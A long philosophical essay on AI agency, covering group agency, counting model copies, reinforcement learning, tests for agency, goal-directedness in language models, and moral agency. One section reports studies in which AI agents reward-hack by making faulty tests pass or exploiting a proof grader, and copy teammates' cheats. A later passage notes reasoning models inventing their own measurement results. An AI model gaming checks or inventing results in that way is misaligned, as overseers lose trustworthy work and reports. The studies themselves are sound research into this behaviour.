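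Some groups include both people and AI systems. One theme of the University of Oxford's July 2025 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* was whether AI systems could belong to a group agent alongside people. The dilemma in the voting example does not depend on whether the voters are people or AI systems. The panel would still face it if a human engineer replaced agent C and voted the same way.

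### How cheating spreads

In 2026, researchers began collecting evidence on how large teams of AI agents behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish honestly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

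When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents from the same model in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that listed each teammate's previous submission and whether it was accepted or rejected. In the first round the file was empty, yet 33% cheated. The increase came from a sentence in the team instructions, not from being in a team. The sentence explained that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when he removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did.

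Once a cheat appeared in the file as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When Vaid added a note that an audit had overturned the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer checked the submissions, it rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 wasn't susceptible, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

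For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. He planted one agent that cheated in every round, along with 64 honest ones. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This comparison is weaker than the comparisons with planted files, because Vaid didn't choose which of the other neighbours would cheat. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

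All of this seems to show only influence between individuals, not group agency. Each agent worked on its own copy of the problem, and nothing combined the results into a decision or pursued a goal for the team. Knowing which model an agent runs on and what it has read helps predict whether it will cheat, but attributing a desire to the network adds nothing to the prediction. A rumour can spread through a town in the same way without the town wanting to spread it. If Vaid had removed the cheaters and the remaining agents had reorganised their work to keep the team's pass rate up, there would be some reason to think that the team had an aim.

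Vaid attributes the spread to social norms, with an accepted cheat signaling what the group tolerates. But he also allows that the file may simply have given working code to agents that couldn't otherwise pass. Some of his results suggest that the social effect is fairly small. All 84 agents copied the cheat when the file presented it as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 still did when the file presented it as the agent's own earlier attempt.

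The teams also weren't jointly committed in Levesque and colleagues' sense, although some agents did what a committed partner should. When the file had no labels, a chat message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the file had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the warning.

Google DeepMind saw something similar in a team of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader, and others picked up its fake proofs from a shared library. The technology site tbreak reports that in the first documented run, the agents solved 37 problems honestly, then used the exploit to clear the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing proofs, warning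 others, filing complaints and proposing stricter checks, but they had no tools to enforce anything. The team also had no procedure for combining its members' views about the cheating into a view of its own. On List and Pettit's approach, that is a good reason to deny that the team was a group agent.

Influence is hard to measure from incidents like this, because the agents that find a cheat may be the ones already looking for it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about another case, in which agents found exploits on a message board, probably only because they were already exploring how to cheat. Vaid's experiments with planted files avoid the problem because he decided which agents would see a cheat.

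### Counting copies

Vaid counts 20,111 agents, of which 16,129 ran on the same OpenAI model. He counts each live session that submits work as one agent, and counts it again in every round, so 408 agents working for three rounds appear as 1,224. This is a reasonable way to report a sample size, but someone could also hold that the sessions on that model were all one agent, running thousands of times.

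The case for counting the sessions as one agent is that they all have the same policy. Given the same instructions and observations, they would respond identically, apart from random variation. On Legg and Hutter's measure, which represents an agent by its policy, they would all get the same score. But the sessions have observed different things. One may have found the faulty test while another is still trying to pass it honestly. Someone using the intentional stance would have to attribute different beliefs to them to predict what each will do next.

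*On Acting Together* proves that a joint commitment reduces to an individual one if both partners are the same agent, which suggests a way to count agents. An agent that discovers its goal is hopeless doesn't need to send itself a message, but two sessions of one model need to message each other, or at least read the same file, so by this test they are two agents. If, before each step, a program gave every session everything the others had observed, the reason for counting them separately would mostly disappear.

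Vaid has some evidence that an agent's conversation history matters more than the model it shares with other agents. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again when they got a new problem and an empty file in the same conversation. When a fresh session of the same model took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, not much more than the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat.

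If we count agents by conversation, one agent can become two. Ordinary use doesn't change a model's weights, so continuing a conversation amounts to running the model on the text so far. A program can copy that text after thirty steps and continue it twice, with tools returning different results each time. The two resulting agents have an equal claim to have done the first thirty steps. Human beings don't divide like this, so we have never needed a way of counting agents that allows for it.

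The right count may also depend on why someone is counting. Suppose the three reviewers of the patch are each right 80% of the time about whether it works. If their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.8<sup>3</sup> + 3 × 0.8<sup>2</sup> × 0.2 = 0.896

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and are copies that always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 80% of the time. Real copies will usually fall between this case and fully independent errors, because they share the same training but may read different files or sample different answers. Three copies can therefore exchange messages as separate agents and still be little better than one at checking a patch.

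## Reinforcement learning and formal tests for agency, from 1999

In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), the philosopher Fred Dretske argued that learning makes a system capable of acting. He held that an agent's thoughts must explain its behaviour, and that they do so only if the system learned to behave that way because of what one of its internal states indicates.

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates this with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Whenever a red pellet is in view, the bird's visual system enters a certain state. Pecking in that state usually brings the bird something tasty, so a connection forms between the state and pecking. The connection formed because the state occurs when red pellets are in view, so Dretske is willing to call the state a belief that a red pellet is there.

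A thermostat also has an internal state that corresponds to the temperature around it, and this state turns on the heating, but only because an engineer connected it to the heating. Dretske's own example is the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Evolution set up that response, and no individual plant learned it, so the plant does not act, and neither does the thermostat.

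Daniel Dennett objected in 1991 that it isn't clear why learning should count toward agency when evolution and design don't. One answer is that a system that learns relies less on what its designers knew. This is a reason to call it more independent, but less clearly a reason to say that other systems never act. A foal walks to its mother within hours of birth, after very little learning, and it would be odd to deny that the foal is acting.

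### Learning what leads to what

Butlin accepts the learning requirement but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it receives a picture, gives each category a probability, and then receives the correct label. An algorithm adjusts the program to make the correct label more likely next time. AlexNet develops internal states that occur when it receives pictures of pandas, and it learns to answer "panda" in those states because of that correlation. This meets all of Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet isn't pursuing anything.

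AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the system is given the right answer for each input and its answers do not affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its actions affect the situation it faces next. Butlin's main example is DQN, a program from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score.

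DQN uses a method called Q-learning, which a much simpler game can illustrate. In the first room, the player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the round, or go through a door, which earns nothing. Behind the door is a chest worth 10 points. For each action *a* in each situation *s*, the program keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward that will follow. After each action it calculates

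error = *R* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *R* is the reward it has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for a little less. It then moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) in the direction of the error.

Suppose the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. The first time it goes through the door, the reward and the estimates are all 0, so the error is 0. It then opens the chest, which gives an error of 10, and its estimate for the chest rises to 5. The next time it goes through the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for the door rises to 2.25. This is more than the coin is worth, so the program now prefers the door, even though going through it has never earned a point.

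Butlin thinks this difference is the one that matters for agency. On this account, a system is an agent if it has learned to produce some outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value, meaning their contribution to later rewards. AlexNet couldn't have learned to do this, because its training compares each answer with its label.

Some familiar systems fail Butlin's test. The chess program that looks four moves ahead and adds up the pieces chooses moves by their consequences, but its programmers supplied the rules and the values, and it learned nothing. Dennett counts such a program as an intentional system, but Butlin says planning with a model somebody else provided isn't enough for agency. A chess program that learned from the results of its own games could qualify as an agent.

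Programs that only learn which of several slot machines pays best don't generally qualify either, because playing one machine doesn't change what is available next. A rat that learns which of two levers gives more food does seem to be acting when it presses one, but its way of learning would also let it exploit a lever that opened a door to a better cage, which the slot-machine program may be unable to do.

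The hardest case for Butlin is a program that mimics DQN. Someone records what DQN does in every situation and uses supervised learning to train the second program to make the same moves. Butlin says that only DQN is an agent, because it learned the moves for their instrumental value, whereas the mimic learned them because they were in its training data. He also accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent straight away.

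People also learn by copying. An apprentice baker may rest the dough for an hour because her teacher does, without knowing why, and she is still acting. Butlin could reply that her copying serves other goals, such as keeping her job, which she learned to pursue in the right way, while the mimic has no other goals. This reply is reasonable, but it makes his account depend heavily on a system's history, and anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find his verdict on the mimic hard to accept. Butlin also excludes language models trained only to predict text, for much the same reason, though many models now undergo reinforcement learning afterwards.

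### Acting for reasons by looking ahead

Q-learning gives a system good habits but no model of where its actions lead. Suppose the program has played long enough for its estimates to settle at 10 for the chest and 9 for the door, and then someone empties the chest. With the same settings as before, the program makes six trips to the empty chest before its estimate for the door falls below the coin's 1 point.

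Another sort of program learns a model of the game. It keeps one table of which situation follows each action and another of the reward in each situation, and it works through the possible sequences of actions to choose one. After finding the chest empty once, it can change one entry in the reward table and take the coin in the next round. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that programs that search ahead with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Given the program's goal, the table entry about the chest is a fact that counts in favour of going through the door, and the program goes through the door because of it.

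In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung replies that this is only goal-directed control, psychologists' term for choosing actions by calculating the value of their outcomes rather than from habit. On Dung's view, acting for reasons also requires that the states representing those reasons belong to the agent as a whole. When a woman reaches for a cup, her brain may compare the likely results of different hand movements, but her reason for reaching is that she wants coffee. The calculations aren't her reasons, and she can't reflect on them or even notice them.

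Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing some and rejecting others. Its beliefs must be separate enough from its desires that the same belief can combine with different desires, and they must change in response to new evidence. Dung says some model-based systems might meet these requirements for beliefs. He leaves open whether a system could act for reasons without being able to reflect on them.

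The example of the cup shows that looking ahead isn't always acting for a reason. But the woman has reasons apart from her brain's calculations, while the program in the game has only its search, so if the search doesn't supply its reasons, it has none. Some of the disagreement is also about words. Butlin grants that philosophers often mean something more demanding by intentional action, and Dung's reflection condition is close to what separates rational agency from intentional agency. Butlin and Dung could agree that the program chooses the door because of what it represents as lying behind it, and that it can't reflect on whether points are worth having.

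### Agents and devices

Dretske's and Butlin's accounts require knowing how a system came to behave as it does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a test that uses only the system's behaviour. The test turns Dennett's contrast between the physical and intentional stances into a calculation.

A device, in their sense, is best described by a rule that takes inputs to outputs, and an agent is best described by a goal it is trying to achieve. A falling stone is a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground would leave its curved path unexplained. The network that proposed moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is an agent, because describing it as a device means listing an enormous number of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat falls in between, since "start heating if the room is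 too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

To calculate how likely something is to be an agent, Orseau and colleagues start by treating the two possibilities as equally probable and then apply Bayes' rule:

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *P*(behaviour | agent) / [*P*(behaviour | agent) + *P*(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, the triangle chooses its next move using only its last move and what is directly in front of it, which still allows about 10<sup>14</sup> different rules. Under the agent hypothesis, it is trying to reach one of the balloons and may make mistakes. The table gives −ln *P*(behaviour) under each hypothesis, which is known as surprise in active inference. The hypothesis with the lower number explains the behaviour better.

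| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Nearly 0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Nearly 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 | Nearly 100% |
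| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

A difference of 6.85 in the magenta case means the movements were about 940 times as probable if the triangle was an agent. The inefficient route to the blue balloon is also strong evidence of agency, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to lead the triangle there.

The verdict depends on which agents the observer considers. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, changed direction before reaching it and went to a different one. If agents are assumed never to change goals, the triangle looks more like a device (a surprise of 64.5, against 92.1 for an agent). When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent's figure fell to 30.3, and the triangle looked more like an agent. The triangle that turned at every wall could not be identified as an agent that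 wanted to avoid walls, because the only goals considered were balloons. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and describe the result as a subjective probability that reflects what the observer already knows.

### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two problems with this test. If a system makes just one choice between left and right, describing its goal can't be any shorter than saying "right". The test also considers only what the system actually does, so it may classify an accident as purposeful. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. Rocks are easy to describe mechanically, so Orseau's test would probably classify this one correctly. Block's conversation machine is a more serious difficulty, because its table takes vastly longer to write out than the goal of keeping up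 a sensible conversation.

Kenton and colleagues propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit meets this test, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become less willing to pay. A rock in a pipe does not, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese either by staying on its feet when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left:

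0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it chooses left, its chance is

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

so it should go right. Now an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the left nine times in ten. The two figures swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start going left. She could instead leave the cheese alone and make the floor so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three-quarters of the time. It should then choose left in order to end up on the right.

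The mouse has to be able to find out about the change, for instance by playing many rounds under the new conditions. If the experimenter secretly moves the cheese in one round, the mouse will go the old way whether or not it is an agent.

The same method can identify the mouse's goal. If the experimenter arranges for the cheese to arrive nine times in ten wherever the mouse ends up, changes to the ice will stop affecting the mouse's choice. This shows that the mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The method separates means from ends by experiment, which the 1943 definition of purpose could not do. It can also show that a torpedo's designers were targeting ships, not the seabed, because they would have built the torpedo differently if ships had moved differently, whatever the shape of the seabed.

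Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly finds every decision and goal in a system if certain assumptions hold. These include that agents always choose the best available policy and that experimenters can change each part of the system separately, which are easier to satisfy in a simulation than with an animal or a company. The procedure also assumes that no two agents have the same goal. If a person and a robot share a goal, it wrongly assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so it would be a poor way to settle whether a team of AI agents is one agent or many.

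### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone rewires the heater in a house so that it cools the rooms. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the house is too cold, and the house gets colder. The thermostat doesn't adapt to the change, so by this test it isn't an agent. But if the designers had known this would happen, they would have made a thermostat that switched the device on when the house was too warm. The thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt, so Kenton and colleagues count this larger system as an agent.

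They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. Engineers often stop training when a program is good enough and then use the fixed policy it has learned. If opening the chest in the game later starts to deduct 10 points, a program with a frozen policy will keep opening it. The program and its training together would have learned to avoid the chest, so the agent is the training system, and the frozen policy is generally not an agent by itself.

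This conflicts directly with Butlin's conclusion that systems that can no longer learn are still agents. He argues that their outputs still result from learning that was sensitive to instrumental value, and that a program becomes an agent gradually during training.

| System | Butlin | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not an agent, since it never learned | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with its designers |
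| Program during reinforcement learning | Becomes an agent gradually | An agent, if we include the training process |
| The same program with its policy frozen | Still an agent | In general, not an agent alone |

Both sides have a point. Suppose two copies of a program play the same game and make identical moves, but an engineer switches off learning in one copy halfway through. It would be strange to say that only the other copy was still acting. A man who absent-mindedly drives to his old office on the first day of a new job is also still acting, although his driving doesn't serve his present purpose. But he will turn round when he notices. A program that opens a chest that ruins its score ten thousand times doesn't look as if it is trying to score points, even if it acquired the habit by trying to score them.

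The two accounts also have different uses. Butlin's account explains where a system's tendencies came from, which is a good guide to what it will do in conditions like those of its training. The test in *Discovering Agents* shows whether the system will pursue the same result when conditions change, which is particularly useful to someone worried about a dangerous goal.

If the process of creation is included, a bacterium and its evolutionary history together seem to make up an agent, by the same reasoning as for thermostats. Had sugar been poisonous to bacteria, natural selection would have produced bacteria that swam away from it. The same applies to the scarlet gilia and its history. Few people would want to call these combinations agents, because natural selection doesn't expect anything. Kenton and colleagues say in their introduction that agents choose actions because they "expect"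 a certain outcome, but they put the word in quotation marks, and their formal test requires only adaptation.

A frozen program can still adapt. The weights of the language model behind the calendar assistant stay fixed while it works, but if the user mentions that the delete command now only hides meetings, the assistant may look for another way to cancel one. That is a change of policy if "policy" means its way of cancelling meetings, but not if it means the function from everything the assistant has read to what it does next.

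### Reference frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that choices like this one are unavoidable. They start from Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, treating adaptivity as a separate fourth condition. They argue that a system can meet each of the four only relative to a reference frame, which is a set of prior commitments about what to count.

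The first example is where to draw the boundary of an agent. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that someone holding a stick might treat it as part of herself or as an object, depending on what she is doing with it. Similarly, in a program trained by reinforcement learning, we can count the random number generator and the part that processes images as part of the agent or part of the environment. The choice can change technical results, such as which policy is best.

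"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" argues that whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the causal model includes. Kenton and colleagues had already made this point about their own procedure for identifying agents. In their example, a mouse chooses which way to move. If the model leaves out that choice and records only where the mouse ends up, the procedure will label the mouse's position as the decision.

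We can describe anything as pursuing some goal, for the same reasons that we can trivially say a rock maximises utility. Abel and colleagues mention a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which we could describe as having that goal. We therefore need a further principle to separate meaningful goals from silly ones. Adaptivity has the same problem. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it counts as adaptive unless we require the policy itself to change.

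Abel and colleagues repeatedly call these choices arbitrary. They say that their argument is philosophical and that they have not formally defined a frame or proved their claim.

A measurement can depend on a frame of reference without being arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and at zero relative to her seat. Neither figure is her "real" speed, but neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, a thermostat adapts to the temperature of a room but not to a change in what the heater does, and both facts hold for any observer. Much of the dispute over frozen policies becomes easier to manage if we specify what a policy does and doesn't adapt to, although this doesn't settle which kind of adaptation agency requires.

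Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and they know which quantities are the same in all frames. Abel and colleagues offer neither for agency. If nearly every sensible frame made a person an agent and a rock not one, the choice of frame would matter little except for things like thermostats. The paper doesn't show whether this is so. On the source of action and adaptivity, it claims only that in some cases at least two plausible frames lead to different answers.

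Some of these disagreements arise because a model is incomplete. If it records the mouse's position but not its choice, adding the choice corrects it. In other cases, both models are complete and accurate. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in which one part of a program, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, predicts how much reward they will bring. In a detailed model, the procedure finds two agents, since the actor tries to get high ratings from the critic and the critic tries to make accurate predictions. In a coarser model, it finds one agent trying to get reward. Someone repairing the critic needs the detailed model, but the coarse one is better for predicting what the whole program will do to its surroundings.

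Barandiaran and colleagues would object most strongly to the claim about boundaries, because they thought a living thing sets its own boundary. Their point that each observer would need another observer is a good argument against making agency depend on somebody's choice. It is much weaker if agency is relational, because a relation between a system and a set of variables can exist without anybody choosing them.

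Other philosophers still look for a single property that underlies agency. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that the ability to model the outcomes of possible actions makes something an agent, whether natural or artificial, and explains the other features of agency. If this is right, some frames are better than others because they pick out this explanatory property. But the proposal seems to exclude simple Q-learning, since a program can learn that the door is valuable without modeling what lies behind it. Butlin's wider category would then need another name.

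Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how useful they are for prediction and explanation, which is again Dennett's standard. "Arbitrary" is therefore the wrong word for their position, because this standard gives a reason to reject some frames. For example, a frame in which a rock has the goal of persuading people that it is a rock does not help anyone predict anything.

### How hard do language models try?

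Once we have settled on a candidate goal, we can measure how strongly a system pursues it. Success alone is a poor measure, because a system may fail through lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared what models achieved with what they could have achieved by using their abilities fully:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

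Everitt and colleagues gave eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic tasks with up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading was off by about 10%. They tested separately how accurately the model could estimate a height when that was its only task, and used this to calculate how tall its tower should have been. If random towers average 15 centimetres and a model with this measuring ability should average 18, a model whose towers average 17.1 scores (17.1 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.7.

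Most models scored below 1, which represents full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built its towers badly without taking them. Models ranked in roughly the same order from task to task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to reach full goal-directedness.

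The score uses performance on the small tasks to estimate ability, so a model that made a half-hearted effort at everything could score 1. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small tasks need less motivation than large ones. They also point out that developers may have trained models to finish quickly, in which case a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing another goal effectively. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the experiments excluded reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own measurements, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

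*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through mazes to a goal square. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and those with more walls. When the researchers rotated a maze, reflected it or swapped the start and the goal, its performance didn't change significantly, so it wasn't simply favouring certain directions.

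They then put a key and a locked door in the maze. The model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door and left the useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. This resembles Kenton's test, because removing the door changes what picking up the key achieves. The model mostly adapted without any change to its stored numbers, but it still had some tendency to go for keys. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but a gap that small in about a hundred pairs of runs could be chance.

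A wrong move can mean that the model isn't pursuing the goal or that it is mistaken about where the goal is. Scheffler's cat, which waits at a mousehole with no mouse inside, illustrates this problem. To distinguish the two explanations, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. So some of its mistakes probably came from an inaccurate map and not from a failure to pursue the goal. As the model reasoned about its next move, information about the maze became less prominent in its internal activity and information about the move became more prominent.

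A probe can find information inside a model that the model doesn't use, and Davidson would want to know what caused the move. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. The researchers paired 396 prompts with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision, in which the model had chosen a different action. The borrowed reasoning substantially affected which action the model preferred, but less so when the model already strongly favoured one. The model's written reasoning is therefore one of the causes of what it does, at least when it is undecided. That makes it better evidence about the model's reasons than an explanation written afterwards, though reasoning that helps cause an action can still describe the reasons for it poorly.

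*Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) applies the same kind of intervention to the plans, memories and constraints that an agent's program records. An agent passes if its action changes when the researchers change the fact that should decide it, and stays the same when they change something irrelevant. The calendar assistant, for example, should act differently if the user marks the supplier meeting as essential, but not if she changes its colour. The paper expressly makes no claim that the models are agents. Passing this kind of test would not be enough to show that they are, since a thermostat also responds to a relevant fact, the temperature, and ignores irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the walls.

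## Moral agency, consciousness and free will in machines, from 2004

The idea that agency depends on how an observer describes a system is older than Abel and colleagues' paper on reference frames. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued that we must decide which of a system's features to observe before we can say whether it is an agent. They used this argument to defend the claim that some software is a moral agent even if it has no mind.

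### Three hundred matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders call a set of observable features a level of abstraction. A car's owner might track where it is parked and whether the alarm is on, while a mechanic looks at the engine and an insurer at the market value. All three can describe the same car accurately.

At a given level, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

- Interactivity: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
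- Autonomy: it can change its own state when nothing outside prompts it to.
- Adaptability: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

Autonomy here is a weak form of independence. The conditions don't require goals, so in that respect they are weaker than those for minimal agency. Floridi and Sanders left goals out partly so that their definition would help address harm done by groups and organisations.

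One of their examples is Menace, a machine for playing noughts and crosses that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes and described in 1961. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and each box contains beads whose colours stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator opens the box for the current position and takes a bead at random. If Menace loses, the operator leaves the drawn beads out of their boxes. After a draw, the operator returns each bead with one more of the same colour, and after a win with three more. If a box held two red and two blue beads and the red move led to a win, the box would then hold five red and two blue, and the chance of playing red in that position would rise from 50% to 71%.

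| What the observer can see | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single game | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A long series of games | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The games and the contents of the boxes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Someone who watches a single game sees no sign that Menace learns. Over many games its play improves, so it seems to be changing the rule it follows. Someone who can also see the beads knows that Menace always follows the same rule, drawing at random from the right box. Only the number of beads changes, and at this level of description that number is part of the machine's state.

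It seems odd that opening a matchbox could turn an agent into a non-agent. Floridi and Sanders can reply that Menace itself hasn't changed, and that some levels of abstraction are better than others, for instance because they explain more. But the level that includes the beads explains why Menace improves, and Menace isn't an agent at that level. For modern software, they prefer a level that hides the code, because users normally can't see it. A company could then end its program's agency, as far as users are concerned, by publishing the code. Similarly, if a neuroscientist could observe the complete state of someone's brain, learning might look like a change of state under fixed laws, and the person would fail the adaptability condition at that level.

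The conditions may also be too easy to meet. In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca argues that an octopus's tentacles satisfy them, which suggests that one octopus could have eight agents attached to it.

### Causing harm without deserving blame

Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents, H and W, each looking after a hospital patient. Both monitor their patients, make flexible decisions and learn from past treatments. H kills its patient, and W cures its patient. One agent is human and the other is a program, but readers can't tell from the description which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents, and they call this "mind-less morality".

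Floridi and Sanders agree that it would be ridiculous to blame a program, so they separate accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of it. It is also responsible, and so open to praise or blame, only if it had the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death, but he had tried to avoid killing him. A rescue dog that finds a buried child is the source of something good, although the dog thinks it is playing a game. When a program causes harm, people can repair it, disconnect it or delete it without supposing that it deserves punishment.

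They suggest how to measure a program's goodness. An email filter could be morally good if it misdirects no more than an agreed percentage of messages. With a limit of 1%, a filter that misdirects 8 messages in a thousand would be good, and one that misdirects 12 would be evil. Most people would call the second filter faulty, and it isn't clear what calling it evil adds.

The practical motive for all this is that it can be impossible to find one person who answers for what a program does. Large teams write software, often using other companies' components, and it may keep changing after release. But calling the program accountable could give its makers an excuse. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels of abstraction to ask whether a program that rewrites itself could free its designer from responsibility. Floridi and Sanders's definitions don't imply that it could.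 If being accountable means only being the source of a harm, a program can be accountable while the people who released it are to blame. The word is misleading, though, because in ordinary English an accountable person has to answer for what she did, which an email filter can't do.

### Makers, zombies and pain

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson objects to any level of abstraction that leaves out the people who design and use a machine. She lists five conditions behaviour must meet to count as an action we can judge morally. The agent must have an internal state that includes intending to act, there must be an outward event, and the internal state must cause that event. The event must also have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone it can help or harm. A computer that sends a signal turning off a life-support machine meets the last four. Johnson says it fails the first because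 intending to act comes from freedom, and a computer behaves from necessity once people have built it and put it to use.

Johnson still doesn't regard computers as morally neutral, because a hospital computer, unlike a falling rock, has its designers' intentions built into it. When a nurse uses the computer, Johnson thinks the designer, the computer and the nurse all contribute to a single action, and we should evaluate all three. This is a sensible way to investigate most accidents involving software. It counts against treating a machine as a moral agent by itself, but not against minimal agency. It counts against intentional agency only if Johnson is right that an intention requires a kind of freedom that machines can't have.

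Other critics object that machines lack consciousness. Himma (2009), in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, defines agents as intentional beings that perform acts. On this definition, dogs are agents but trees aren't, because growing leaves isn't an act. Only people are rational agents, since only they can deliberate on reasons. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, cites Himma for the claim that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. If so, an unconscious machine can't be a rational agent, or a moral agent if moral agency involves deliberating.

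Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes a similar argument about sentience, which she defines as the capacity to feel at least pleasure and pain. Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for being late, but never feel sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms are something like moral zombies in the tasks they take over from us. In her example, a robot sees someone struggling with heavy groceries and offers to carry them. The robot is only following an instruction. The person's aching arms aren't a reason for it to help, because it doesn't care about them and doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

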